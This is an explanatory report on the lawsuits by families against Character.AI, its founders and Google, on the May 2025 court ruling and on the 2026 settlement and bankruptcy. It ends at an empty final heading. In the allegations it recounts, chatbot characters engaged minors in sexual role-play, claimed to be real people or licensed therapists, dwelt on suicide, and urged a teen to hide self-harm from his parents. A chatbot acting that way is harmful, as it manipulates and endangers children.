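# The Character.AI and Google settlement of the Garcia case and other family lawsuits, 2026

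## Who sued Character.AI and Google, and what did they allege?

In January 2026, Character Technologies, the California company that makes the chatbot app Character.AI, reached a settlement in principle with families who had sued it over harm to their children. Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, also joined the settlement, which covers five lawsuits in four states. A settlement in principle is an agreement on the main terms that the parties reach before signing a final contract and getting any court approval the law requires.

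Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, filed the best known of the five suits on 22 October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case summary by Tech Justice Law, one of the two groups of lawyers who represented her, it was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company. The parties settled before a jury heard any of the five cases, so most of what the public knows about the children comes from complaints and press releases. The families' lawyers wrote these to win, although the complaints do reproduce chat logs and journal entries.

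### The app

Character.AI lets people talk with chatbots that play characters. The replies come from a large language model, a system that learns to generate text by training on huge amounts of it. Character Technologies released a web version in September 2022 and a phone app the next year, and by late 2024 users had downloaded the app more than 10 million times. Basic use was free, and a subscription at $9.99 a month bought faster replies and extra content.

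Some characters were ready-made, including celebrities, figures from films and television, tutors and therapists. Users could also make their own from a name, a short description, an opening greeting and a longer "definition", usually a sample of dialogue, and share them or keep them private. Garcia's lawyers argued in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) that this gave users very little control. They pointed out that the company's model wrote every line after the greeting, and that users could not see what their characters wrote to other people. A tester working for them used an account registered to a 13-year-old to make a character with the instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual. After a few exchanges, the character's text had her kissing the tester. The testing lasted about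 two hours, so it can't show how often this happened. The lawyers wanted to show that the harmful text came from the company's own system because a US federal statute shields online services from most liability for what their users post.

The app also imitated human habits. It showed three dots before a reply appeared, as if a person were typing, and the replies contained hesitations such as "Uhm" and "Heh". Many characters insisted that they were real people when users asked. Garcia alleged that these features were unnecessary and that the company chose them to keep users talking.

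The app was rated 12 and over in Apple's store until the summer of 2024. Garcia alleged in her first complaint that the rating changed to 17 and over in about July. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) (the May 2025 order) gives the month as August. Both dates are months after Sewell's death. Judge Anne Conway, who presided over the case in Orlando, issued the order on 21 May 2025 and let most of Garcia's claims go forward.

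### Sewell Setzer

According to Garcia, Sewell began using Character.AI on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday. He chatted with a teacher character and a supposedly licensed therapist character, but mostly with characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys Targaryen. By May or June he had become withdrawn and had quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. He slept badly, and the school cited him six times for lateness. When his parents took his phone away, he looked for other devices. Late that year he began paying for a subscription with a cash card meant for school snacks.

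His parents sent him to a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and advised less time on social media.

Garcia alleged that several characters engaged Sewell in sexual role-play, although he had mentioned his age in chats. In its messages, the Daenerys character said it loved him and asked him to stay faithful. Garcia also alleged that when Sewell wrote about suicidal thoughts, the character kept returning to the subject, and that the company neither offered help nor alerted his parents.

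On 23 February 2024, after trouble with a teacher, his parents took his phone until the end of the school year. He wrote in his journal that he could not stop thinking about the Daenerys character. On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged messages with the character, and died shortly afterwards. (The May 2025 order has 28 February 2025, a misprint: Garcia had sued four months before that date.)

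Judge Conway's long retelling of the story adds no independent support for it. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, a request to end a suit early because the law gives no claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she had to accept Garcia's facts. The chats and the journal are good evidence that Sewell was deeply attached to the character. It is harder to show that the app caused his decline, and Garcia's complaint relies heavily on timing to do so. Also, users could edit a character's replies, and some of Sewell's saved chats are labeled "edited". Garcia's lawyers acknowledged this and wrote that they could not tell whether the original replies had been more or less harmful. They expected the company's own records to resolve this.

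### The legal claims

Garcia relied mainly on product liability law, which holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. Under strict liability, one part of that law, a plaintiff must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Garcia alleged that the app was defective in its design and in its lack of warnings to children and parents. To show that a safer design was feasible, her lawyers listed changes the company could have made, such as stopping characters from using the word "I", removing the typing dots, and restricting sexual material to adults. These claims depended on an app being a "product" in law. The defendants denied that it was, and argued that the constitutional protection of free speech barred every claim.

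Garcia also alleged negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and a form of negligence based on violations of laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Through the wrongful-death and related claims, she sought compensation for her son's death and the loss of his company. Under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, she alleged that the company had misrepresented its product, including through its age rating and characters that posed as real people or therapists. She also claimed unjust enrichment, alleging that the company had no right to keep the subscription fees or, more valuable in her view, the children's conversations it used to train its model. Her last claim was intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct. She sought money and a halt to the use of her son's data.

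Garcia amended the complaint on 9 November 2024, according to the timeline in Tech Policy Press's *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. Another version followed by July 2025, and MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025) notes that it gave more detail about Google's alleged role.

### Why the families sued Google

The case against Google, which did not run Character.AI, rests on events that began before Character.AI existed. Shazeer and De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public. Google refused, citing its policies on safety and fairness, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. They left in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies.

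In May 2023 the company became a customer of Google Cloud, which supplied the specialised chips for its model. Google also held a convertible note, a loan that the lender can turn into shares. Under a $2.7 billion agreement on 2 August 2024, Google licensed the company's model and rehired both founders, along with several key employees. The licence was formally non-exclusive, but the defendants told Judge Conway that only Google had one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that Shazeer now co-leads work on Google's Gemini model and De Freitas is a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

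Garcia inferred from this that the founders had left Google to build, outside its safety rules, something Google wanted but would not put its name to. She alleged that Google had contributed money, staff and technology and was in effect a co-creator of the app. She pleaded much of this "on information and belief", meaning that she believed it but could not yet prove it. The evidence on what the founders knew is firmer. They co-wrote Google's paper on LaMDA, which warned that people tend to treat human-like chatbots as human even when they know they are not.

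Google answered that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI, and that investing in the company and selling it computing services did not make Google an accomplice. The timing partly supports this defense in Sewell's case, because the $2.7 billion deal came five months after his death and cannot have contributed to it. The remaining links to Google are the LaMDA work, the cloud contract and the investment. Insurance Journal (2025) observed that other technology companies might hesitate to make similar deals if Google failed to persuade the judge.

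### The other four suits

Duffy's CNN story *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* cites court documents showing that the defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. An earlier version, carried by the broadcaster KION, adds that Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center represented the plaintiffs in all five cases, including Garcia's. The five can be identified from the center's announcement of three new suits on 16 September 2025, which also listed two earlier ones, Garcia's and one from Texas (Social Media Victims Law Center, 2025). The legal news service Law360 links its report of the settlement to the dockets of the Texas case, *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025) in Colorado and *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* in New York. By elimination, the remaining suit is the second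 Colorado case.

All four families' suits named the same defendants as Garcia's original one: Character Technologies, Shazeer, De Freitas, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet. (Garcia told the court in April 2025 that she wished to drop Alphabet.)

Two mothers sued in the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas on 9 December 2024. *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (A.F. and A.R., 2024) describes a boy of 17, J.F., and a girl of 11, B.R. According to the complaint, J.F., who is autistic, began using the app at 15. His parents had set Apple's controls to block anything rated above 12, but the app's rating was low enough to avoid the block. He stopped eating properly, lost twenty pounds, attacked his mother when she took his phone, and began to harm himself. The complaint includes screenshots in which characters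 disparaged his parents, discouraged him from telling them about his injuries, and presented killing one's parents as an understandable response to limits on screen time. It also includes replies in which one character urged him to stop and to call a hotline. B.R. started using the app at nine, presumably after giving a false age, and her mother alleged nearly two years of exposure to sexualised chats. The mothers asked the court to take the app offline until the company had fixed it, and accused the company of collecting young children's data in breach of federal privacy law.

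J.F.'s mother, A.F. (2025), later told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of A.F.* that her son was living in a residential treatment centre. She said the company had forced the family into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court hearing, by relying on terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. She said those terms capped the company's liability at $100.

**Colorado, Juliana Peralta.** Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in federal court in Denver on 15 September 2025 over the suicide of their daughter Juliana, of Thornton, who died on 8 November 2023, aged 13. She had been confiding in a chatbot named Hero, according to the suit as described in The Washington Post's *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025). The parents alleged that chatbots drew her into sexually explicit conversations and away from her family and friends. They also alleged that she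 told the chatbots several times that she planned to end her life, and that the company neither intervened nor pointed her to help.

**Colorado, T.S.** The parents of a 13-year-old girl from Larimer County filed in the same court at about the same time. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) dates the three September suits to the 15th and 16th, while Law360 dates them all to the 15th. T.S. needed a smartphone for health apps because of a medical condition. Her parents blocked internet access through Google's Family Link and vetted each app she asked for. In August 2025 they discovered that she had been using Character.AI anyway. They alleged that she had received obscene messages that left her isolated and confused.

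**New York, "Nina".** A mother identified as P.J. sued in the federal court for the Northern District of New York, also in mid-September 2025, on behalf of her 15-year-old daughter, "Nina". P.J. had believed the app was a creative-writing aid suitable for 12-year-olds. She alleged that its characters engaged Nina in sexual role-play and manipulated her feelings. In December 2024, P.J. blocked the app after reading about Sewell's death, and Nina attempted suicide. Nina survived and no longer uses the app. P.J. also made a direct claim against Google over the app's age rating in the Play Store.

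Public information about the three September suits comes mostly from the lawyers' press release, which is less detailed than the Texas complaint with its screenshots. But the suits complicate Google's position because Nina and T.S., according to their families, were still using the app after the August 2024 licence deal.

A Virginia family filed another suit against the company, separate from these five, in December 2025, alleging that its chatbot had sexual chats with an 11-year-old (Mealey's, *Family Alleges AI Chatbot Carried On Sexual Chats With Child*, 2025). Virginia is not among the states in the January settlement.

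### What the company changed before it settled

Character Technologies raised the app's age rating in summer 2024 and added safety features on 22 October 2024, the day Garcia sued. The new features included a pop-up that directs users to a suicide-prevention hotline (Michigan Public, 2024). A.F. and A.R. argued that if the company could introduce such features so quickly, it could have had them from the start. That is a fair point about feasibility, but weaker evidence that the features would have protected their children. A.F. and A.R. also complained that the company did nothing to check the ages users gave. If T.S.'s parents are right, her case suggests that this was still true in 2025.

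Character.AI made its largest change in October 2025, when it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 and introduced an age-verification system to sort users into age groups. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was investigating how chatbots affect children. The company presented the ban as a precedent that put teenagers' safety first and went further than its competitors had. Lawyers for the families told *Fortune* that they were concerned about how the company would carry out the ban and how a sudden cut-off would affect young users who had come to depend on the chatbots.

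## What had the courts decided before the parties settled?

No court had decided whether Character.AI harmed any of the children. The most important ruling came in May 2025, when Judge Conway let all but one of Garcia's claims go forward. A month earlier, a judge in Texas had sent two other families' claims to private arbitration.

Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so the defendants could later use evidence to dispute anything she wrote that Garcia "sufficiently alleges". The law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give plaintiffs "false hope".

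### Are a chatbot's words protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims. They based this on the rights of users, who they said were entitled to receive what the characters wrote. Their lawyers also warned of a "chilling effect" on the AI industry, according to a news report on Middle Tennessee State University's website.

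Garcia replied that the company could not assert its users' rights. Normally a party can assert someone else's rights only if the two have a close relationship and something hinders that person from asserting those rights. Courts relax this rule for sellers who assert their customers' rights. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that barred young men, but not young women, from buying weak beer. Conway compared Character Technologies with that vendor and ruled that it could assert its users' rights.

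The remaining question was whether the characters' output was speech. The defendants compared it to conversations with computer-controlled characters in video games and with other people on social media. Conway found these comparisons undeveloped. The Supreme Court protected video games in 2011 because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media company's selection of other people's posts as expression. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

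Garcia argued that speech requires someone who intends to express something. Conway agreed with the defendants that courts apply this intent test to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to words, but she concluded that words must also be expressive to count as speech. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barrett wrote that an algorithm built to remove posts with a particular message carries out its owners' choice. She asked whether that would still be true if the owners told a language model to remove "hateful" posts and left it to determine which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was closer to this second situation "at this stage", and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

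In May 2025, Judge Conway decided only that the First Amendment did not end the suit at that stage. She left open whether the chatbot's output is speech, and the defendants could raise the defence again with evidence about how the model produces its replies. She cited another Florida federal case, *W.W. v. Orlando Health*, in which the judge let claims proceed because there was no ruling the court had to follow and other courts disagreed. Conway also did not decide what would follow if the output is speech, including how much protection it has when the listener is a child and whether that protection would stop a suit over something like a missing age check.

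*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), calls Conway's analysis "cursory" and argues that AI output deserves the same protection as expression people create with any other tool.

The best reply is that a person using a tool normally decides what to say with it. Nobody at Character Technologies chose the sentences Sewell read, and Sewell wrote only his own side of the conversation. It was also up to the defendants to explain why the comparison with older media held, because they had asked for dismissal.

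FIRE still has a point, because Conway had already accepted that listeners have rights of their own, and it is not obvious why those rights should depend on a human author. Barrett's remarks were one justice's questions about removing posts, not writing replies. Conway's reasoning might not have survived a full argument on appeal, but that is a weak reason to think she should have ruled for the defendants on this question before anyone had produced evidence.

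### Is the app a product?

Florida courts follow a legal guide on strict liability, the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which never defines "product". Its examples are objects such as a car, a water heater and a chair. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Garcia answered that it had features of both a product and a service.

Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products. They rejected product liability claims over *Dungeons & Dragons* literature and over a video game that a mother said had inspired a player to stab her son. Rulings on social media platforms conflict. Conway drew on a Florida trial court's decision in *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a plaintiff hit by a Lyft driver blamed the ride-hailing app for distracting the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app rather than the ideas in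 it.

Conway made the same distinction. She treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of design were the lack of age checks and reporting mechanisms, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. The sexual messages and the remarks about suicide were content, but she reasoned that the harmful exchanges "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so Garcia could rely on them as the result of a bad design.

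That reasoning favors plaintiffs. Almost any harmful message in an app is possible only because of how someone built the app, so a broad reading would treat very little as content alone. Some features are also both design and content. A missing age check is clearly design, but a character's "Uhm", or its claim to be human, reaches the user as words. There was also little Florida authority for the reasoning. *Brookes* was one trial court's ruling. Conway also quoted a recommendation from a second Florida case, about the dating app Grindr, but no judge had adopted it when the parties ended that case.

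### Could Google be liable?

Conway accepted two theories against Google, one of which treats it as the maker of a component. A component supplier is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in building the component into the finished product and this made the product defective. Google said Garcia had not identified any Google technology in Character.AI.

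Conway ruled that Google could be liable as a component maker if Garcia's allegations were true. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was first built at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property to the app, and that the app could not have existed without the specialised chips in Google's cloud. Conway agreed that it would not be enough if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public.

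The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and ignoring warning signs does not count. It also requires substantial help, which ordinary business services usually are not. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that the Islamic State's use of social media platforms did not make the companies that ran them liable for a terrorist attack. Conway distinguished that case because anyone could use those platforms, whereas Google had tailored its services to the needs of one sophisticated customer. On the knowledge requirement, she pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA.

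NetChoice and Chamber of Progress (2025), two technology trade groups, asked Conway to let Google appeal this ruling immediately. In a summary of their brief, NetChoice argues that *Taamneh* requires intentional participation in a wrongful act, and that the ruling creates uncertainty for companies that supply internet infrastructure. The objection has some force, since cloud companies routinely tailor computing services to large customers. The argument about Google's knowledge also has a gap. Google's research concerned LaMDA, so it is weak evidence of what Google knew about Character.AI unless the two models were closely related, which Garcia had yet to prove.

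### The founders

The founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, argued that the Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual rules on out-of-state defendants did not give the court that power. She relied instead on the "alter ego" exception, under which a court that has power over a company may also have power over its owners. She had to show that the founders controlled the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form fraudulently or improperly, and that this misuse caused the harm.

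Conway did not decide whether she had jurisdiction over the founders. The complaint never used the phrase "alter ego", but it alleged that the founders had written much of the model's code themselves and directed the company's conduct. It also alleged that they had set the company up to get around Google's safety rules and later left behind "a shell". Conway denied the founders' motions for the time being and gave Garcia 90 days to gather evidence on jurisdiction, after which the founders could try again. TJLP's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, presents the order as letting the claims against the founders go forward, but it did so only provisionally.

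### Which claims survived?

Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not let Garcia amend it. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for this claim, and all the conduct here took place online. Even if the conduct was outrageous, it was directed at Sewell, and Garcia, his mother, was not present.

The negligence claim was harder to decide. A person ordinarily has no legal duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless they have custody or control of that person, as a hospital has of a patient. Garcia argued that the company's control over its chatbots was enough, but cited no legal authority. Conway instead found a duty under a Florida rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released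 the app.

Some of the other claims survived partly because the defendants had argued poorly against them. The claim under Florida's child-exploitation law stayed in because neither side had seriously addressed whether written role-play counts as simulated sexual activity under that law. On the failure-to-warn claim, the defendants objected that Garcia had not alleged any habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's use of technology, but Conway knew of no authority that required such an allegation.

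Conway let the deceptive-practices claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Sewell had believed the characters were real. She noted that Garcia had never specifically alleged that he believed the therapist character was licensed. On unjust enrichment, Conway rejected the argument that Google had benefited indirectly from models trained on users' chats. She allowed the claim on the narrower allegation that Google had received the user data itself, including Sewell's, and added that the evidence might disprove this.

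### From the order to the settlement

Both defendants asked to appeal before final judgment, Character Technologies on the speech ruling. A federal judge can permit an immediate appeal on a debatable legal question if an early answer might significantly shorten the case. FIRE filed a brief in support, and two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, proposed another, *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025) reported that Conway turned down four requests to file outside briefs, calling them unhelpful.

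In July she also refused to allow an immediate appeal. According to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025), she refused because the case would go on even if the defendants won the appeal, and because the appeals court would have to examine Garcia's factual allegations, not just a point of law. FIRE had argued that the speech question was too important to leave unanswered for years, or perhaps forever. The parties settled before an appeals court could consider it.

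Garcia filed her second amended complaint on 1 July 2025. It added Sewell's father as a plaintiff, dropped Alphabet, and removed claims that Conway had dismissed or the parties had agreed to withdraw. The exchange of evidence produced messages that Sewell had written in the minutes before his death. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read the messages but she could not, because Character Technologies claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

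Both founders tried again in August to be dismissed from the case. In a motion filed on the 19th, Shazeer argued that the alter-ego exception applies only when the company is based in Florida, and Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation with its main office in California. He described the company as a functioning business with a board, outside accountants, about $200 million from investors and some 150 employees by the time he left it. He denied that Google's safety policies had played any part in his leaving Google, and argued that even if they had, developing an unsafe product would not amount to misusing a corporation.

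Garcia's side answered in September that the founders had known the dangers, dominated the company's management and taken part in the misconduct, according to Law360's *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (2025). Dominating the company is directly relevant to the alter-ego test. Knowledge and participation fit the test less well, because it also depends on whether the founders abused the corporate form. Shazeer seems to have had the stronger argument, especially as Conway's order had quoted a version of the test that refers to a "resident corporation".

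She did not rule on it before the settlement, as far as the public record shows. *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* (Capriel, 2025) reported on 5 December that Garcia was still arguing that one of the founders should stay in the case. The next event in Law360's dated list of news about the suit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, is the settlement in January.

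### The Texas arbitration order

On 10 March 2025 Character Technologies asked the federal court in Marshall, Texas, to send the claims of J.F. and B.R. to arbitration instead of hearing them. The company said in its motion, which A.F. attached to her Senate testimony, that both children had accepted the terms of service when they opened their accounts, J.F. in July 2023 and B.R. in August 2024. According to the complaint, both children were using the app well before those dates. The company acknowledged that they might have used it without an account or had other accounts. Google and the founders made the same request, although the parents had not signed the terms, according to MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025).

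The mothers had tried to cancel any such agreements on their children's behalf, since the law often lets minors back out of contracts. The company replied that, under the terms, an arbitrator had to decide every dispute about the arbitration clause, including whether it was enforceable. Magistrate Judge Roy Payne granted the requests to arbitrate in April. According to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025), his brief order gave no written explanation and referred to reasons he had stated orally.

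According to Character.AI, every version of its terms since the public launch had contained an arbitration clause, and every user had to accept the terms. The company could therefore demand arbitration from almost any family that sued. The clause also ruled out jury trials and group claims. Conway's order mentions no demand for arbitration in Garcia's case.

A.F. told the Senate subcommittee that the company had threatened her family with years of appeals unless they agreed to arbitrate, and had then refused to take part once the family had begun arbitration. The threat was credible because a company can appeal immediately if a judge refuses to order arbitration, and the lawsuit generally stops during the appeal.

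An arbitrator later found that one child's claims fell outside the arbitration clause, and the court let them resume in October 2025, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). The dispute over arbitration had delayed that family's case by about six months, and the arbitrator's decision did not stop Character Technologies from demanding arbitration with other families.

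## What was agreed in January 2026, and was it carried out?

The families, Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to end all the claims between them, but published records don't show that they completed the deal. Judge Conway closed Garcia's case on 7 January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement, and in April the court gave them more time. No public report records a payment, a judge's approval or a final judgment in any of the five suits. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October.

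### The January filings

The parties settled through mediation, in which a neutral person helps the two sides negotiate but can't impose a result. They did not announce when the mediation took place, but they probably reached agreement in December or the first days of January, since in early December Garcia was still opposing one founder's attempt to leave the case.

The earliest filing with a reported date was made in Texas on Tuesday 6 January, when the two sides jointly asked the federal court in Marshall to stay (pause) the case. According to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026), they told the court that the settlement would probably also resolve similar cases.

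On 7 January the parties told the Florida court that they had "agreed to a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them" (quoted in AFP, *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*, 2026). Tiku (2026) reported in *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* that the companies and families made joint filings in all five cases that week, and that Conway dismissed Garcia's suit late on the Wednesday.

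Other reports seem to disagree about Florida. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes motions to stay in all four states, while Mealey's *Family Settles AI Chatbot Negligence Suit Against Character Technologies* (2026) has the Florida judge dismissing the case. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida confirmed the dismissal in an order of 11 June 2026 on a later dispute, writing that the parties had given notice of the settlement on 7 January and that the court had "dismissed and closed the case". The reports can both be right if the parties asked for a stay and Judge Conway dismissed the suit instead. In the other three states, the reports mention only requests for a stay.

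After the dismissal, the parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. An order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in an unrelated insurance case, filed in 2016, shows how this kind of dismissal works. The judge dismissed that case "without prejudice", which leaves the plaintiff free to sue again, and gave the parties 60 days to submit an agreed final order or ask to reopen the case. After that, the dismissal became one "with prejudice", which bars the plaintiff from bringing the same claims again.

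If Conway's order followed that pattern, Garcia had until 7 April to revive her suit if the deal collapsed. After that date, she could only have enforced the settlement as a contract, perhaps through a new lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) that a federal court does not automatically keep the power to enforce a settlement after dismissing the case. Plaintiffs have a reason to want an agreed final order because it can preserve that power.

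### What the parties disclosed

According to the filings, which list the settling parties, the deal covers every claim between them. About a week later, Character Technologies and the Social Media Victims Law Center issued a joint statement. Legal Newsline quotes it as announcing "a comprehensive settlement in principle of all claims" in the families' lawsuits against the company "and others" over alleged injuries to minors.

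The rest of the statement concerned safety. It credited Character.AI with "innovative and decisive steps" for teenagers over the past year and said the company would press the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards. It also said the families would continue their public advocacy and the two sides would keep working together. The praise was generous, given that the families' lawyers had spent more than a year calling the app dangerous by design. The company may have bargained for it, but there is no public evidence that it did. Google was not a party to the statement.

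The parties kept the terms private. The Associated Press (2026) found none in the filings, so any figure for what the families received is a guess. It is also unknown how the defendants divided the cost, or whether insurers paid part of it. The division became more important once Character Technologies was bankrupt, because money owed by Google is much more likely to be paid.

Nolan noted that the filings contain no admission of liability. Defendants rarely admit liability when they settle, so the lack of an admission is not evidence of whether the app harmed the children.

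The parties also did not announce any safety change that the settlement required. The ban on open-ended chats for under-18s came before the deal, so the settlement did not cause it, though the lawsuits may have contributed to it. The Texas mothers had asked for the app to be taken offline, but it was still running when the company filed for bankruptcy. Neither side has said whether the company stopped using Sewell's data.

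Part of this secrecy comes from the rules for court-ordered mediation. When a judge in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida sends a case to mediation, the court's *Middle District of Florida Local Rules* (2025) require an order that keeps the substance of the mediation confidential. Without the judge's permission, the participants may disclose only that they settled. The rules don't prevent the parties from publishing the final contract if they all want to, but these parties evidently did not.

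### Which settlements needed a judge's approval?

AFP and the Associated Press reported that judges still had to approve the settlements. Adults can usually settle a private lawsuit without a judge deciding whether the terms are fair. Whether these families needed approval depends on whose claims they were giving up.

Children generally can't sign away their own legal claims, so an adult has to do it for them. That adult may have a conflict of interest. For example, a parent who sues both personally and for a child may be dividing one sum between the two of them. Courts therefore usually review a child's settlement before it binds the child. The judge looks at whether the amount is reasonable, how much of it the lawyers will take, and how the money will be kept safe until the child grows up. Some judges appoint an independent guardian to advise the court.

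Three of the children in the five suits were clearly still minors in January 2026: B.R. in Texas, T.S. in Colorado and Nina in New York. J.F. was 17 when his mother sued in December 2024, so he had turned 18 by then and could decide for himself, unless a court found that he lacked legal capacity.

Wrongful-death cases follow different rules, which vary by state. In Florida, the relatives entitled to compensation are called survivors. While a suit is pending, a settlement needs court approval if a survivor objects to the amount or to how the family divides it, or if it affects a survivor who is a child or lacks legal capacity. Sewell's parents were both plaintiffs by then, so if neither objected and no other relative qualified as a survivor, Garcia's settlement may not have needed approval. Juliana Peralta's parents were also adults suing over a child's death, but Colorado law governs their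 case.

### What happened after January?

The most detailed record is from Florida, and it exists largely because of a dispute between lawyers. On 12 February 2026 Newsome Law, an Orlando firm, filed a charging lien, a lawyer's claim to be paid out of a client's recovery. The firm said that one of its employees had worked on Garcia's case and that it had not been kept informed about the deal. Law360 still described the settlement as "pending" on 24 February.

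The court struck out the lien in its June order. The firm's own records showed that, on the dates it gave, the employee was working for a different firm, which has since dissolved. The firm claiming the lien also failed to produce the signed fee agreement it relied on. The order doesn't include the amount at stake.

According to a footnote in the same order, the court gave the parties more time to seek a final order or reopen the case on 10 April, three days after the original 90 days ran out. The parties had therefore not concluded the matter three months after the announcement. The footnote does not give the new deadline or the reason for the delay. The fee dispute may have contributed, since it left open who was entitled to part of the money, but settlements with several defendants are often slow to finalise anyway.

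The June order doesn't mention a final judgment, and the docket leaves little room for one, since only one document number falls between the April extension (271) and the June order (273). But the parties could have completed the settlement without a final judgment. If the dismissal worked like the one in the insurance case, it would have become final without another order once the extended deadline passed.

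Less is known about the other four suits. Law360's lists of its own coverage, which run to late May or June 2026, show nothing after 7 January for *A.F., on behalf of J.F. et al v. CHARACTER TECHNOLOGIES, INC* in Texas, the Montoya case in Colorado or the P.J. case in New York. The same is true of *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, apparently the suit by T.S.'s parents. The lists record news stories rather than every court filing, so they could easily miss a routine dismissal, and judges often let parties seal the details of a child's settlement. The lack of coverage does not show that the deals fell through, but no published source confirms that the judges paused these cases, approved the settlements or closed the suits.

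### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 in the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, as blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". His statement includes the lawsuits among the causes but gives no indication of how much they mattered. The company was also competing with much larger firms, and its previous chief executive had left for Disney the month before the filing.

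Character.AI reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). The company said it would wind down the app if it could not find a buyer. Matthew Bergman, the families' lawyer, declined to comment.

Its largest creditors included Kentucky, Pennsylvania and an unnamed minor, all with claims from litigation. Being listed as a creditor doesn't mean the company accepts the debt, because bankrupt companies have to list disputed claims too. The minor may be "A.D.", whose guardian filed a statement in the bankruptcy on 29 October (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). Those initials match none of the children in the five settled suits.

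Published accounts don't show whether the company still owed the five families anything. If it did, they would normally be unsecured creditors, who share whatever remains after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid. If the parties had not yet signed the final contract, the company would have needed the bankruptcy judge's permission to go through with the settlement.

The families might have to return even money they had already received. Bankruptcy law sometimes lets a company recover payments it made to creditors in the 90 days before it filed, which here means from mid-July, so that a few creditors don't do better than the rest. The bankruptcy generally would not affect money from Google. The families' position therefore depends heavily on who was to pay and when, which the parties never disclosed.

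### Can other families still sue?

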